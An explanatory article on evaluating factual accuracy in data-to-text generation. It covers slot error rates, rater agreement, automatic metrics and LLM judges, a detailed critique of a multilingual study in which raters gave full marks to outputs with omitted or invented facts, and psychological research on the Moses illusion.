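# Why human raters miss or tolerate factual errors in generated text

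## How people and programs check generated text for accuracy

Computer programs now write weather forecasts, match reports, product descriptions and replies to customers. Researchers call this natural language generation, or data-to-text generation when the program starts from structured data, such as a booking record or a table of sports statistics. An obvious question about data-to-text output is whether it matches the data.

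Developers check generated text for accuracy in two ways. They can have people, called raters, read and judge the text, or they can run an automatic metric, a program that scores it. Many raters are crowd workers, whom researchers hire through an online platform and who usually have no expertise in the subject. Researchers have usually regarded human judgement more highly, and van der Lee, Gatt and colleagues (2019) called it the gold standard for assessing a system's overall quality in *Best practices for the human evaluation of automatically generated text*. But raters often give full marks for accuracy to texts that omit or invent facts, and in those cases their scores differ from those of metrics that check each fact.

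### One record and one faulty sentence

Take an invented restaurant with this record:

- name = The Copper Kettle
- food = Italian
- price range = cheap
- area = riverside
- family-friendly = yes

Each line is a slot, one item of data that the text should express. Suppose a system produces the sentence "The Copper Kettle serves cheap Italian food by the river and has a five-star customer rating."

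The sentence includes four of the five slots. Leaving out that the restaurant welcomes families is an omission. The five-star rating is a hallucination, a statement that the input or the world does not support. The rating isn't in the record, and if real customers gave the restaurant two stars, it would also be wrong about the real restaurant. If the system had written "expensive" instead of "cheap", the price slot would be present but have the wrong value.

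The slot error rate turns such errors into one number. Dušek, Novikova and Rieser (2019), in *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation*, their report on a contest between restaurant-description systems, give the formula:

slot error rate = (missed + added + wrong values + repeated) / slots in the input

The rate for the Copper Kettle is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 2/5, or 40%. Replacing "cheap" with "expensive" would raise it to 60%. The rate can exceed 100% because invented facts are counted in the numerator but not in the denominator. It also gives every error the same weight, so omitting a remark about families counts as much as getting the restaurant's name wrong.

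Definitions vary a little between papers. *Search and Learn* (2021) does not count repetitions, which makes no difference here. *Attention Is Indeed All You Need* (2021) counts missed, incorrect and repeated mentions. Under that definition, the same sentence scores 20% if an invented rating does not count as an "incorrect" mention.

Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, distinguish statements that are absent from the data from statements that are false in the world. If a system reports a five-star customer rating for the Copper Kettle that is missing from the data but happens to be correct, the statement is an error only when checked against the data. Thomson and Reiter have their raters mark only statements that are false in the world, because they think this fits what users want. The slot error rate, by contrast, counts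 errors against the data.

### The tasks raters do

Researchers ask raters about accuracy in several ways. The table shows what a careful rater might record for the Copper Kettle sentence.

| Task | What the rater records | Answer for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no accuracy | One verdict on the text | "Inaccurate" |
| 1-to-5 scale | One grade for the text | Perhaps 2 or 3 |
| Preference | The better of two texts | Depends on the rival text |
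| Counting | How many facts the data support or do not support | Four supported, one unsupported |
| Span annotation | Each wrong stretch of text and its error type | "five-star customer rating" |

Human evaluations usually use rating scales or preference ratings. In the 2018 papers of two conferences, van der Lee and colleagues counted 14 uses of a five-point scale, 10 of preference ratings and only 6 of a two-point scale. Both yes/no verdicts and 1-to-5 grades give a single score to the whole text. In *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it*, van Miltenburg, Clinciu and colleagues (2021) object that such scores are too coarse to show what went wrong. The instructions also affect which errors raters mark. In *CLSE*, Chuklin, Zhao and Kale (2022) told raters to mark a text as inaccurate if anything in it contradicted a reference text, so an omission alone would not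 count.

A preference gives even less information about accuracy. A rater who picks the Copper Kettle sentence over a clumsy but complete alternative records only that preference, and both texts may be full of errors.

Counting facts is a more direct way to check accuracy. Thomson and Reiter describe earlier work by Sam Wiseman and colleagues, who showed people single sentences from computer-written basketball reports and asked them to count the facts that the game data supported and the facts that it contradicted. Neither count includes facts that were omitted.

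In span annotation, the rater highlights each error and labels it. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues, 2025) defines an annotation as a start position, an end position, a category and, optionally, a reason. Thomson and Reiter use six categories: incorrect number, incorrect name, incorrect word, context error (a phrase that leads the reader to a false inference), not checkable and other. Their raters also write a correction. The work is slow. Annotating a 300-word basketball story cost about 30 dollars in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. For *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data* (2026), three of the researchers did the annotation themselves because they judged the task too complex for crowd workers.

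Even when raters highlight each error in a text, the number of errors depends on convention. If a report credits one basketball player with another's 30 points and 6 rebounds, a rater can mark two wrong numbers or one wrong name. Thomson and Reiter told raters to choose whichever reading needs fewer corrections. Omissions are a larger problem because there are no words to highlight, so Kasner and colleagues advise combining span annotation with another method where omissions matter.

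### Combining several raters

Most studies have more than one rater judge each text, so they need a rule for combining the answers. Chuklin and colleagues average the scores of three raters, who each give 1 for accurate or 0 for inaccurate, so a text that only one of them rejects gets 0.67. Thomson and Reiter use the majority answer of three raters. A third rule is to take the union, which keeps every error that any rater reports.

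Keeping every error that any rater reports (the union) gives different recall and precision from keeping only those that a majority reports. Recall is the share of real errors that are found, and precision is the share of reported errors that are real. Suppose each of three raters has a 40% chance of noticing an error, independently of the others. At least one notices it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³), so the union has a recall of 78%. At least two notice it only 35% of the time, so a majority vote has lower recall than a single rater. However, the union has lower precision because it also keeps every false alarm. Real raters are not independent, since an error that one person overlooks is often hard for the others to notice too. Extra raters therefore help less than this calculation suggests. Van Miltenburg and colleagues still consider a larger number of annotators especially relevant when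 the aim is to detect all the errors.

### Automatic metrics

Some metrics check facts. Others measure only how much a text resembles a reference text, which a person wrote for the same input.

BLEU, a resemblance measure that came from machine translation, counts how many of the output's single words and two-, three- and four-word sequences also occur in the references. It lowers the score of outputs that are shorter than the references, and it doesn't check the output against the record. Suppose the reference is "The Copper Kettle serves cheap Italian food by the river and welcomes families." An output that swaps "cheap" for "expensive" keeps nearly every word and scores well. "Families on a budget can get an Italian meal on the waterfront at the Copper Kettle" is correct but scores close to zero.

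BLEURT is a neural network that Thibault Sellam and colleagues trained on human ratings and published in 2020. It compares the output with a reference and predicts the score a rater would give, so it penalizes paraphrases less than BLEU does. It still measures likeness to a reference, and it may have learned any leniency in the human ratings.

Slot matching checks facts with a script that searches the text for patterns a programmer has written for each slot value ("riverside", "by the river"). This works very well on machine-written text, which tends to repeat the same phrasing. *Semantic Noise Matters for Neural Natural Language Generation* (2019) reports that its script matched 99.93% of slots correctly, judged against a manual check of a system's outputs. Scripts have more trouble with freer wording. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*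 (2020), a keyword matcher had a recall of 1.00 on one system's outputs and 0.55 on sentences that people had written. Patterns also cover only the slots that somebody listed, so a script for restaurant records might catch an invented customer rating but would miss an invented rooftop terrace.

The same 2020 paper proposes a more flexible check that uses an entailment model, a neural network that judges whether one sentence follows from another. Each slot becomes a short sentence, such as "The Copper Kettle is family-friendly." If the generated text does not entail that sentence, the system omitted the slot. If the slot sentences together do not entail the generated text, the system added something. With one noisy slot set aside, the method reached a recall of 97.6% on human-written restaurant sentences, though it classified only 76.5% of them correctly overall.

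An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to score a text or list its errors. In a 2025 study, Kasner and colleagues gave several models the same data, text and guidelines as human annotators, and had them highlight spans and give reasons. Annotating a thousand outputs cost about 500 dollars with crowd workers and 3.60 dollars with o3-mini, an OpenAI model. Whether such a judge checks facts depends on the prompt. If the prompt leaves out the source data, the judge can check the text only against a reference text or its own general knowledge. Even with the data, it can misread. One model flagged an error on the grounds that the data contained no wind-speed measurements, when it did.

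A metric designed to check facts can still miss errors, so its recall has to be measured, as a human rater's does. Thomson and Reiter tested a metric that extracts names and numbers from basketball stories and compares them with the game data. Systems had been scoring above 90% on this metric. Compared with human annotation, it found 34% of the wrong numbers, with 57% precision, and 39% of the wrong names, with 76% precision. It could not report other kinds of error.

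### Agreement between raters

Measuring recall takes a list of the real errors, and most studies have none. What they can report is how far the raters agree.

The simplest measure of rater consistency is raw agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. When one answer is very common, raw agreement can be high by chance. Artstein and Poesio's 2008 survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describes a case where 95% of items belong under one label and 5% under another. Two people who assign the labels at random in those proportions will agree on 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 90.5% of items. Accuracy labels for a good system are similarly skewed, since most of its outputs are accurate.

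Chance-corrected agreement subtracts that part. Cohen's kappa, for two raters, is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where chance agreement follows from how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. In the 95-to-5 case, an observed agreement of 90% gives (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. Krippendorff's alpha rests on the same idea in terms of disagreement: 1 minus observed disagreement divided by the disagreement that chance would produce. It copes with any number of raters, with graded scales and with missing answers, as James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, explains.

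When errors are rare, these coefficients can make good raters look unreliable. For *ragR* (2026), two annotators checked 30 statements and disagreed on only one, but kappa was 0 because one of them had judged every statement supported. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) lists four studies with raw agreement above 85% and an alpha below 0.45, all with few positive labels. It makes sense to report both raw agreement and a coefficient, but many researchers report neither. Among the papers with a human evaluation that van der Lee and colleagues surveyed, 12.5% gave an agreement coefficient, mostly between 0.3 and 0.5.

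Raters can have a high agreement coefficient and still miss the same errors. Suppose two raters judge 100 outputs, of which 20 contain a wrong value, 30 contain only an omission and 50 are clean. If both raters look only for contradictions, they reject the 20 and accept the other 80. Their kappa is a perfect 1, but they have caught only 20 of the 50 faulty outputs, a recall of 40%. Artstein and Poesio compare this to witnesses who share a prejudice and are wrong together. According to James, it can happen in annotation work when guidelines oversimplify the task or when deadlines are so tight that everyone makes the same superficial judgement.

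### Missing an error and tolerating it

Suppose the Copper Kettle sentence no longer includes the invented rating, so its only error is leaving out the record's fifth slot, which is about families. Three raters each give it 5 out of 5 for accuracy. Ana missed the error because she skimmed the record and didn't notice the slot. Ben and Carla noticed the omission but tolerated it, Ben because he thinks diners won't care and Carla because her instructions mentioned only contradictions. Their identical scores don't show who missed the error and who tolerated it.

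A checklist of slots, or more time, would help Ana but not Ben, who needs to know how much an omission should lower the score. Carla needs the researcher to rewrite the question. Ben may not be mistaken, because van Miltenburg and colleagues define an error as something incorrect with respect to the data, an outside source or the communicative goal. If the customer asked only for cheap Italian food, a sentence that doesn't mention that the restaurant welcomes children may still serve that goal. Low scores are also ambiguous, because a rater who gives a 3 may have spotted the omission or disliked the style.

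To tell whether a rater missed an error or tolerated it, a researcher needs more than the score. The researcher can have raters list the errors before they score, and count a listed error as tolerated if the rater deducted nothing for it. Or the researcher can point out the error afterwards and ask whether the rater had seen it, though the rater may misremember.

Span annotation reduces but does not remove the doubt about whether a rater missed an error or tolerated it. In Thomson and Reiter's basketball stories, the combined annotations of three raters yielded 418 errors, and for 117 of these, one of the three had marked nothing. Thomson and Reiter allow that the rater may have overlooked the error or not considered it one, but after looking at the cases, they judged that most were real errors the rater had missed. In their pilot work, however, raters disagreed about the word "frontcourt",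 which some take to mean three players and others two. A rater who leaves "The Bucks' frontcourt did most of the damage" unmarked may therefore have checked the figures carefully and found the sentence true under their own definition.

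## A study in which raters gave full marks to outputs with missing and invented facts

In December 2022, Chuklin and colleagues presented a paper at a workshop on evaluating language generation that suggested raters tolerate errors in texts full of facts. The paper was mainly about the grammar of names. A Russian noun, for example, changes its ending with its role in the sentence, so a program that pastes a name into a ready-made sentence often gets the ending wrong. The researchers collected names with varied grammar in 34 languages and used some of them to test several systems in French, Russian and Marathi, a language spoken in India. While comparing the scores, they noticed that all three raters had marked some French outputs as accurate even though these left out or invented facts.

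### The systems and the raters

The test sentences came from the Schema-Guided Dialog dataset, a collection of English conversations in which a virtual assistant books hotels, finds restaurants and so on. Each of the assistant's sentences is labeled with the service, the action (such as confirming a date) and the slots. Chuklin and colleagues put new names into the English sentences and had professionals translate them into the three languages.

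Most combinations of service, action and slots had three examples. Two went into the training data and one into a test set, so the systems had been trained on the situations in this test, though with other names. The French part of this test set has 233 sentences. Another test set, with 277 sentences per language, covers situations that were not in the training data.

The raters judged text from five sources:

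- **Machine translation:** Google Translate, applied to the English sentence.
- **Data-to-text model:** mT5, a multilingual neural network with 13 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on 451 examples per language.
- **Templates:** translated training sentences with gaps, into which a program copies the slot values unchanged.
- **Corrected templates:** the same sentences after another neural network has fixed the grammar.
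- **Human:** the professional translations.

A template should never omit or invent a slot value, because the program fills every gap and adds nothing else. But templates exist only for situations in the training data.

Three crowd workers rated each output, with the English sentence beside it as a reference. They had to mark the output as "inaccurate if any information contradicts the English reference", and its accuracy score is the average of their three verdicts, from 0 to 1. They also graded how grammatical the output sounded, from 1 to 5, and the average of those grades is its fluency score. Chuklin and colleagues say the accuracy instruction catches hallucinations and similar errors, but they do not mention omissions.

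The raters agreed fairly well about accuracy, with a kappa of 0.77 in French, 0.69 in Russian and 0.63 in Marathi. They agreed less about fluency (0.43, 0.51 and 0.35). Even agreement about accuracy as high as that in French does not show that the raters found the errors.

### The French results

These are the French scores on the situations that the systems had seen in training:

| Source | BLEU | BLEURT | Accuracy | Fluency |
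|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 4.19 |
| Templates | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 4.31 |
| Corrected templates | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 4.48 |
| Data-to-text model | 0.41 | 0.65 | 0.91 | 4.64 |
| Human | – | – | 0.94 | 4.63 |

The raters scored the data-to-text model highly. Its accuracy equalled that of the corrected templates, its fluency matched that of the professional translators, and neither score differed significantly from the human one. The accuracy gap between 0.91 and 0.94 is about 21 verdicts out of 699 (three for each of the 233 sentences). However, the model scored below the templates on both automatic metrics.

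Chuklin and colleagues then read the model's outputs and found that it "still frequently makes grave mistakes", though they do not say how frequently. One possible explanation they give is that people may have "a tolerance for hallucinations or missing facts when there are many of them" in one utterance. "Them" could refer to the errors, but it probably refers to the facts, because a later caption uses the phrase "many pieces of information". They cite a study of machine translation by Markus Freitag and colleagues as consistent with this explanation.

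The table alone is weak evidence that the raters were too generous. BLEU and BLEURT apparently used the human translation as their reference, which gives templates an advantage because they are also professional translations of sentences for the same kind of situation.

The French raters may also have been too hard on the templates. Uncorrected templates scored only 0.88 for accuracy, although they should contain every slot value, and correcting their grammar raised the score significantly, to 0.91. Perhaps some raters took grammar mistakes for factual ones. In *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, crowd raters tended to mark down accurate texts that were ungrammatical or badly organized. If the French raters did the same, the corrected templates, which still contained some grammar mistakes, deserved more than 0.91, and they tied with the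 data-to-text model partly because the raters were too harsh on them. The Russian results don't fit this explanation, because correcting the grammar there raised fluency from 3.95 to 4.21 but left accuracy at 0.79.

So the evidence that raters tolerated errors has to come from individual outputs, and the paper prints four from the data-to-text model that got full marks despite an error.

### The Amsterdam booking

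In the first of these, the assistant has to confirm a hotel booking with four slots:

- number of adults = 5
- city = Amsterdam
- check-in date = July 24, 2019
- check-out date = April 22, 2021

The guests would be staying for almost 21 months, but the English reference has the same dates, so for the raters this was not an error. The data-to-text model wrote a French sentence with the correct arrival and departure dates and then asked whether that was right. It mentioned neither the five guests nor Amsterdam. With two slots missed and none added, wrong or repeated, the slot error rate is

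(2 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 50%

Chuklin and colleagues also list the closing question as a departure from the reference, but it adds no fact and is a natural way to confirm a booking. All three raters gave the output an accuracy score of 1.

The other systems kept all four values. Google Translate misread "checking in" and "checking out", so in its version the customer "verifies" something on each date. A script that looks only for the slot values would find no error there, though a French reader might well be puzzled. The plain template had "5 personne", without the plural ending. The corrected template restored the ending and matched the human translation word for word, which shows how large the templates' advantage on BLEU and BLEURT can be.

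The omission matters because an assistant reads a booking back so that the customer can catch mistakes. A customer who hears only the dates can't notice that the assistant has the wrong city. Chuklin and colleagues reasonably say that such a model would be a problem for real users.

But nothing in the French sentence contradicts the English one. Both dates are right, and it doesn't mention the city or the number of guests. A rater who noticed both omissions and followed the instruction exactly would still have marked the output as accurate. In some places the paper describes the raters as missing such errors, and in others as tolerating them. The scores fit either description.

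Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by asking about omissions separately. In *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch* (2025), six experts in language technology judged 300 outputs that three systems had generated from short lists of facts. They answered separate yes/no questions about hallucinations, omissions, repetitions and awkward language. They found no hallucinations in one system's outputs, but 6% of those outputs had an omission. If the experts had marked only contradictions, that system would have had a perfect accuracy score.

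### The three outputs with the lowest BLEURT scores

The other three examples are the data-to-text model's French outputs with the lowest BLEURT scores. All three raters marked each of them as accurate.

| English reference | Model's output | Error | BLEURT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The single word "Satire." | Announces that it will start playing a satire from "the techno music album" | Invented album | 0.11 |
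| Confirms a taxi's destination, asks how many people will ride and what type of ride they want | Confirms the destination and asks how many people will ride | Missing question about the type of ride | 0.16 |
| Checks a taxi's destination, asks for the number of seats and the type of ride, names "Pool" and "Luxury" as options | Asks whether the customer wants a "luxury, unisex" ride at the right address, and for how many people | Invented word "unisex" | 0.18 |

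Crowding cannot explain the "Satire" example, because the reference contains only one fact and the addition was obvious. The wording of the instruction is a better explanation. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the input, from extrinsic ones, which add information to it. Compared with the one-word reference, the techno album is an extrinsic hallucination. "Satire" does not rule out a techno album, so a rater who took the instruction literally had no contradiction to mark. The model may not have invented the album at all, since it may have been in the data the model received. The paper prints the record for the Amsterdam booking but not for this example.

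The second output leaves out a question. A question isn't true or false, so omitting it contradicts nothing, and the assistant can still ask it in its next turn. The slot error rate is 1/3 if the destination and the two requests count as three slots, and zero if only the destination counts.

The third output fits the tolerance explanation best. Its reference contains a destination, two requests and two named options, and a rater checking all of these might have skipped over "unisex" or decided it did not matter. The word is so strange that at least one of the three raters probably noticed it, so tolerance is somewhat more likely than a miss. But "unisex" is again an addition, and the rater may have thought it contradicted nothing. The model also turned an open question about the type of ride into a suggestion of luxury. Chuklin and colleagues do not mark that change as an error, although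 it arguably distorts the reference more than "unisex" does.

None of the four outputs contains a clear contradiction. They show that three raters can unanimously accept a sentence with half of its facts missing, and that researchers who rely on such ratings may overrate a system. They are much weaker evidence that raters failed to follow the instruction.

### BLEURT as the standard of comparison

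Chuklin and colleagues write that BLEURT "successfully catches the mismatch" in the three examples. Each example does have a low score and does differ from the reference, but the score may be low for other reasons. BLEURT was not built to check facts, and its score also reflects fluency. Meaning and fluency tended to go together in the human ratings it was trained on, and Google Research, which publishes the metric, calls the distinction between the two "somewhat fuzzy". Google Research also warns that the scores are noisy and recommends averaging them over many sentences to judge a system. Picking out the lowest-scoring sentences instead selects for noise as well as errors.

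The BLEURT scores in the taxi examples follow the facts only loosely. In the version that the study used, 0 indicates a random output and 1 a perfect one. The second output has the correct address and the correct question about passengers, and its only fault is that it omits another question. Yet it scores 0.16, which is close to the score of a random text and slightly below the 0.18 of the output with an invented word. In the "Satire" example, the output would probably have scored badly even if every addition had come from the record, because a full reply was compared with a single word.

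A larger test, *TRUE* (Honovich et al., 2022), gives an idea of how well BLEURT can detect factual errors. It compared twelve metrics on texts that people had already labelled as factually consistent or inconsistent with a source. One of its measures, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a metric scores a randomly chosen consistent text above a randomly chosen inconsistent one, so guessing gives 50%. BLEURT averaged 71.4% and a large entailment model 81.5%. BLEURT therefore picks up some factual errors, but it ranks such a pair wrongly more than a quarter of the time. The texts were all in English, and none came from structured data, so the figures may not carry over to French booking confirmations. *TRUE* also does not count omissions as inconsistencies, so it does not measure how well BLEURT would detect the missing guests and city in the Amsterdam booking.

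It is also not very surprising that the raters gave all three of the lowest-scoring outputs full marks, because most outputs got full marks. The model's average accuracy was 0.91, which is an average loss of 0.09 per output. An output that fell short lost between a third of a point (if one rater rejected it) and a whole point (if all three did), so between 9% and 27% of the outputs fell short and between 73% and 91% got full marks. If the three examples belong to this test, as the discussion in the paper implies, then three outputs drawn at random would all have had full marks with a probability between 0.73³ and 0.91³, or 39% to 75%. The result is therefore about what one would expect if BLEURT's scores and the raters' verdicts were unrelated. That might be because the raters overlooked what BLEURT detected, or equally because BLEURT reacted to wording that the raters rightly ignored.

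Chuklin and colleagues draw a modest practical conclusion that holds despite these objections. They advise researchers to use automatic metrics alongside human scores to flag outputs for a second look, which in this case turned up a booking confirmation without a city. A noisy metric is good enough for this, because someone reads the flagged outputs before deciding whether the metric or the raters were right.

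### Whether the number of facts made the difference

If crowding makes raters tolerate errors, they should accept more errors as the number of facts grows. The study can't show whether they did, because Chuklin and colleagues did not vary the number of facts or report accuracy scores by the number of slots. The printed examples show no pattern either. Their references range from one fact to about five items, and the paper does not say how many count as "many".

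*Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* provides some indirect evidence from another dataset. Dušek and Kasner compared their entailment metric's verdicts with crowd ratings and checked whether the two disagreed more often when the input had more facts. Disagreements should become more common if raters let more errors through in texts crowded with facts and the metric does not. The correlation between the number of facts and the disagreements was −0.05, so disagreements became very slightly rarer as the number of facts rose. This counts a little against the crowding explanation. It would count for more if the inputs had been longer and if the metric were equally reliable on short and long inputs, which the comparison cannot establish. Dušek and Kasner call their datasets "relatively limited".

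To test directly whether the number of facts affects raters' judgments, a researcher could take correct sentences with two, four and eight facts, delete or change one fact in each, and tell the raters plainly that omissions count as errors. If the raters accepted more of the faulty eight-fact sentences than the shorter ones, the number of facts would be the likely cause.

### The same model in unfamiliar situations

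Chuklin and colleagues also had raters judge the systems on situations that were absent from the training data. On these, the data-to-text model did much worse:

| Language | Model, seen situations | Model, unseen situations | Machine translation, unseen | Human, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Russian | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Marathi | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.92 |

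All the figures are accuracy scores from human raters. The Russian score for seen situations came from a different group of raters, so the drop from 0.72 to 0.50 may be partly due to differences between the raters.

Raters working under the same instruction were willing to call this model inaccurate, and in Marathi they did so in more than half of their verdicts. In Russian, the model scored much higher than Google Translate for fluency (4.35 against 3.70) but 0.29 lower for accuracy. The gaps were smaller in French, where the model scored higher for fluency (4.58 against 4.43) and lower for accuracy (0.78 against 0.96). If raters generally forgave factual errors in fluent text, they would not have given these scores.

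BLEURT ranked the two systems in the same order as the raters' accuracy scores in all three languages. The raters and BLEURT also agreed about Marathi in the seen situations, where the corrected templates beat the data-to-text model by 0.82 to 0.66 on accuracy and by 0.78 to 0.69 on BLEURT. Both preferred the corrected templates in Russian too, though the caveat about the different raters applies. The conflict that led to the tolerance hypothesis therefore comes from one language and one of the two test sets. The model also wrote its most fluent sentences and had its highest accuracy score in that setting.

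Different kinds of error could explain why raters were strict in one test and lenient in the other. In unfamiliar situations, the model may have written more wrong values, such as a different city or date, which contradict the reference. In familiar ones, it may mostly have dropped or added details, which the instruction allowed. This is a guess, because the paper prints no outputs from the unfamiliar situations. Sorting the model's errors in both tests into contradictions, additions and omissions, and counting how many of each the raters rejected, would settle the question without new ratings.

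## Why an error is easier to miss among many facts

Chuklin and colleagues suggested that raters tolerate errors in texts with many facts, but could not test the idea with their ratings. When there are many facts, a rater may not check them all and so miss the error, or may notice it and forgive one slip among ten facts. Much of the relevant evidence from psychology comes from people answering trick questions or searching pictures, so applying it to raters takes some inference.

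### The steps of checking a text

To check a text against a record, a rater has to split the text into claims, find the evidence for each claim, compare the two, judge how serious any mismatch is, and turn the findings into a score. Take the sentence "The Copper Kettle serves cheap Italian food by the river and has a five-star customer rating." Each step can go wrong:

| Step | What might go wrong | Result |
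|---|---|---|
| Split the text into claims | The rater treats "cheap Italian food" as one claim and checks only "Italian" | A wrong price is missed |
| Find the evidence | The rater sees no customer rating in the record and assumes it is somewhere else | The invented rating is missed |
| Compare | If the sentence had "by the lake", the rater might take it for a match with "riverside" | The wrong location is missed |
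| Judge severity | The rater thinks diners won't mind an invented rating | The error is tolerated |
| Give a score | The rater has no rule for what one bad claim in five should cost, and gives full marks | The error is tolerated |

The evidence for a fact can be hard to find. Thomson and Reiter point out that a home game of the Memphis Grizzlies, a basketball team, will probably be in Memphis, even if the data do not list the city. A rater who checks against the data has to decide whether such an inference counts as support. Systems may also use different data, including data from other games, so a researcher would need several interfaces to show raters the right input.

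The work of checking also grows faster than the number of facts. Suppose the rater checks each claim by reading the record from the top until they find the matching line. On average, they will read 3 × 2 = 6 lines to check three claims against a three-line record, and 10 × 5.5 = 55 lines to check ten claims against a ten-line record.

Checking a text's claims against the record covers only what the text states. To find omissions, a rater also has to go through the record and look for each item in the text. Checking the Copper Kettle sentence claim by claim will not reveal that it omits "family-friendly = yes", because nothing in the sentence mentions families.

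The entailment metric in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference* explicitly checks the record against the text and the text against the record. In one example, the record describes Blue Spice as a pub in the riverside area, and the text is "You can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area." The metric gives a 97% probability that the text entails the riverside location but only 4% that it entails "Blue Spice is a pub", so it reports that fact as omitted. When it checks whether the record entails the text, it also reports a hallucination, because nothing in the record mentions children.

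Human raters can easily skip checking whether each fact in the record appears in the text. In the Amsterdam booking, a rater who checked the French sentence claim by claim would have found two correct dates and stopped, without looking for the city or the number of guests.

### Three models of a rater

Simple models help to show when crowding would matter. In each of the following three, the rater either passes or fails a text.

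Suppose first that a rater has the same chance r of noticing each error, independently of the others, and fails the text on noticing any. With k errors, the chance of noticing at least one is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If r is 0.4 and the rater notices each error independently, the rater fails 40% of texts with one error, 78% of texts with three and 92% of texts with five. The number of correct facts does not enter the formula, so under this assumption an error is no easier to miss among many facts than among few. A long text with one error is as likely to fail as a short text with one error, and a long text with several errors is more likely to fail.

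A more impatient rater might check only m of the n facts, chosen at random. The chance of finding a single error is m/n. A rater who checks three facts always finds the error in a three-fact text, but finds it only 30% of the time in a ten-fact text. Partial checking therefore produces the reported effect, because the rater misses errors in the facts they don't check. The effect is weaker if longer texts also contain more errors. With three errors among ten facts, the same rater finds at least one of them 71% of the time (1 − 7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8).

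Another rater might see every error but fail a text only if more than a fifth of its facts are wrong. This rater would fail a text with one error in three facts (33%) but pass a text with one error in eight (12.5%). That would also produce the reported effect, but because the rater tolerates the error rather than misses it.

The three raters' full marks for the Amsterdam booking are easier to explain if they didn't check whether each slot in the record appeared in the text, or if they followed the instruction to mark only contradictions. Partial checking and tolerance for a certain share of errors explain the marks less well. The text included the two dates but omitted the other two slots, so a rater would have had to tolerate errors in half the slots. If each rater had checked two slots at random, the chance that all three would have checked only the dates is (1/6)³, or about 0.5%.

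Chuklin and colleagues' remark could also mean that raters are more tolerant of texts with many errors. None of the three models would produce this effect, because in each, an extra error never makes a text less likely to fail.

### An experiment to separate missing from tolerating

A researcher could test whether raters check only some of the facts or tolerate a small share of errors by giving them texts of three and eight facts, with one wrong fact in each text. One group would work as usual. A second group would have to check one highlighted fact before giving a verdict. This would be the wrong fact in the faulty texts and a correct fact in some additional, error-free texts, so that the highlighting wouldn't reveal whether a fact is wrong. A third group would have to fail any text with even one error.

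The table shows the share of faulty texts that each rater would reject. The partial checker checks three facts, plus any highlighted one, and the tolerant rater accepts a text if no more than a fifth of its facts are wrong.

| Condition | Partial checker, 3 facts | Partial checker, 8 facts | Tolerant rater, 3 facts | Tolerant rater, 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual instructions | 100% | 38% | 100% | 0% |
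| Wrong fact highlighted | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| One error fails the text | 100% | 38% | 100% | 100% |

Highlighting an error helps only if the rater would have missed it, and the strict rule changes a verdict only if the rater would have noticed the error and tolerated it. Raters probably do some of both, and the sizes of the two improvements would indicate how much missing errors and tolerating them each contribute.

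### Reading a wrong word without noticing it

Psychologists have good evidence that people often look at a wrong fact without seeing that it is wrong, contrary to what the models assume. When asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most people answer "two", even if they know that the Bible story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson demonstrated this Moses illusion in 1981. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) summarizes the original experiments. Erickson and Mattson warned people that some questions might be unanswerable, but across four such questions, people still answered as if the question were correct 52.3% of the time. When they turned the questions into statements and asked whether each was true or false, people accepted 26.5% as true. The illusion disappeared when they replaced Moses with Nixon.

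People may overlook a wrong name in a question, or they may notice it and answer the question that was meant. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) describes how Reder and Kusbit tested this in 1991. They asked some students to catch wrong words and others to ignore them and answer the gist. If people noticed the errors anyway, ignoring them should have been harder, because it adds a step. But the students who answered the gist were faster and made fewer mistakes, which suggests that most of the errors were missed rather than tolerated.

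Reder and Kusbit's results also suggest that checking failed when the students compared the wrong word with what they knew. The students had read "Moses" and knew about Noah, but accepted a partial match between the two. They had not skipped the wrong word, since they spent, if anything, slightly longer on it when they missed the error. The correct fact was not hard to remember either, because studying it beforehand did not help them catch more errors.

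*The Moses illusion* reports that the best-supported explanation is that people inspect a word closely only after flagging a possible mismatch. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures who received commands from God, so people often don't flag "Moses." If raters compare facts in the same way, they should be worst at catching plausible substitutions, such as a basketball player's name in place of a teammate's. They should easily catch something as odd as the "unisex" taxi ride in the French ratings.

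Speckmann and Unkelbach doubted that the gist experiment had ruled out politeness, because it relied on people remembering and following their instructions. So they put the option "This question can't be answered in this form" under every question. The 200 crowd workers who took this version each saw 40 questions, 20 of which contained a wrong term, and they gave the "Moses" answer to 52.6% of those with a wrong term. Ignorance explained very little of this, since leaving out the questions whose facts a worker did not know lowered the rate, averaged by worker, only from 54% to 52%.

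Paying for correct answers did not help much either. In another of their experiments, 315 students either received nothing extra or gained 15 or 30 cents for each correct answer and lost the same amount for each wrong one. They gave the "Moses" answer to 48%, 45% and 40% of the faulty questions respectively. Paying raters more would therefore probably not reduce missed errors by much.

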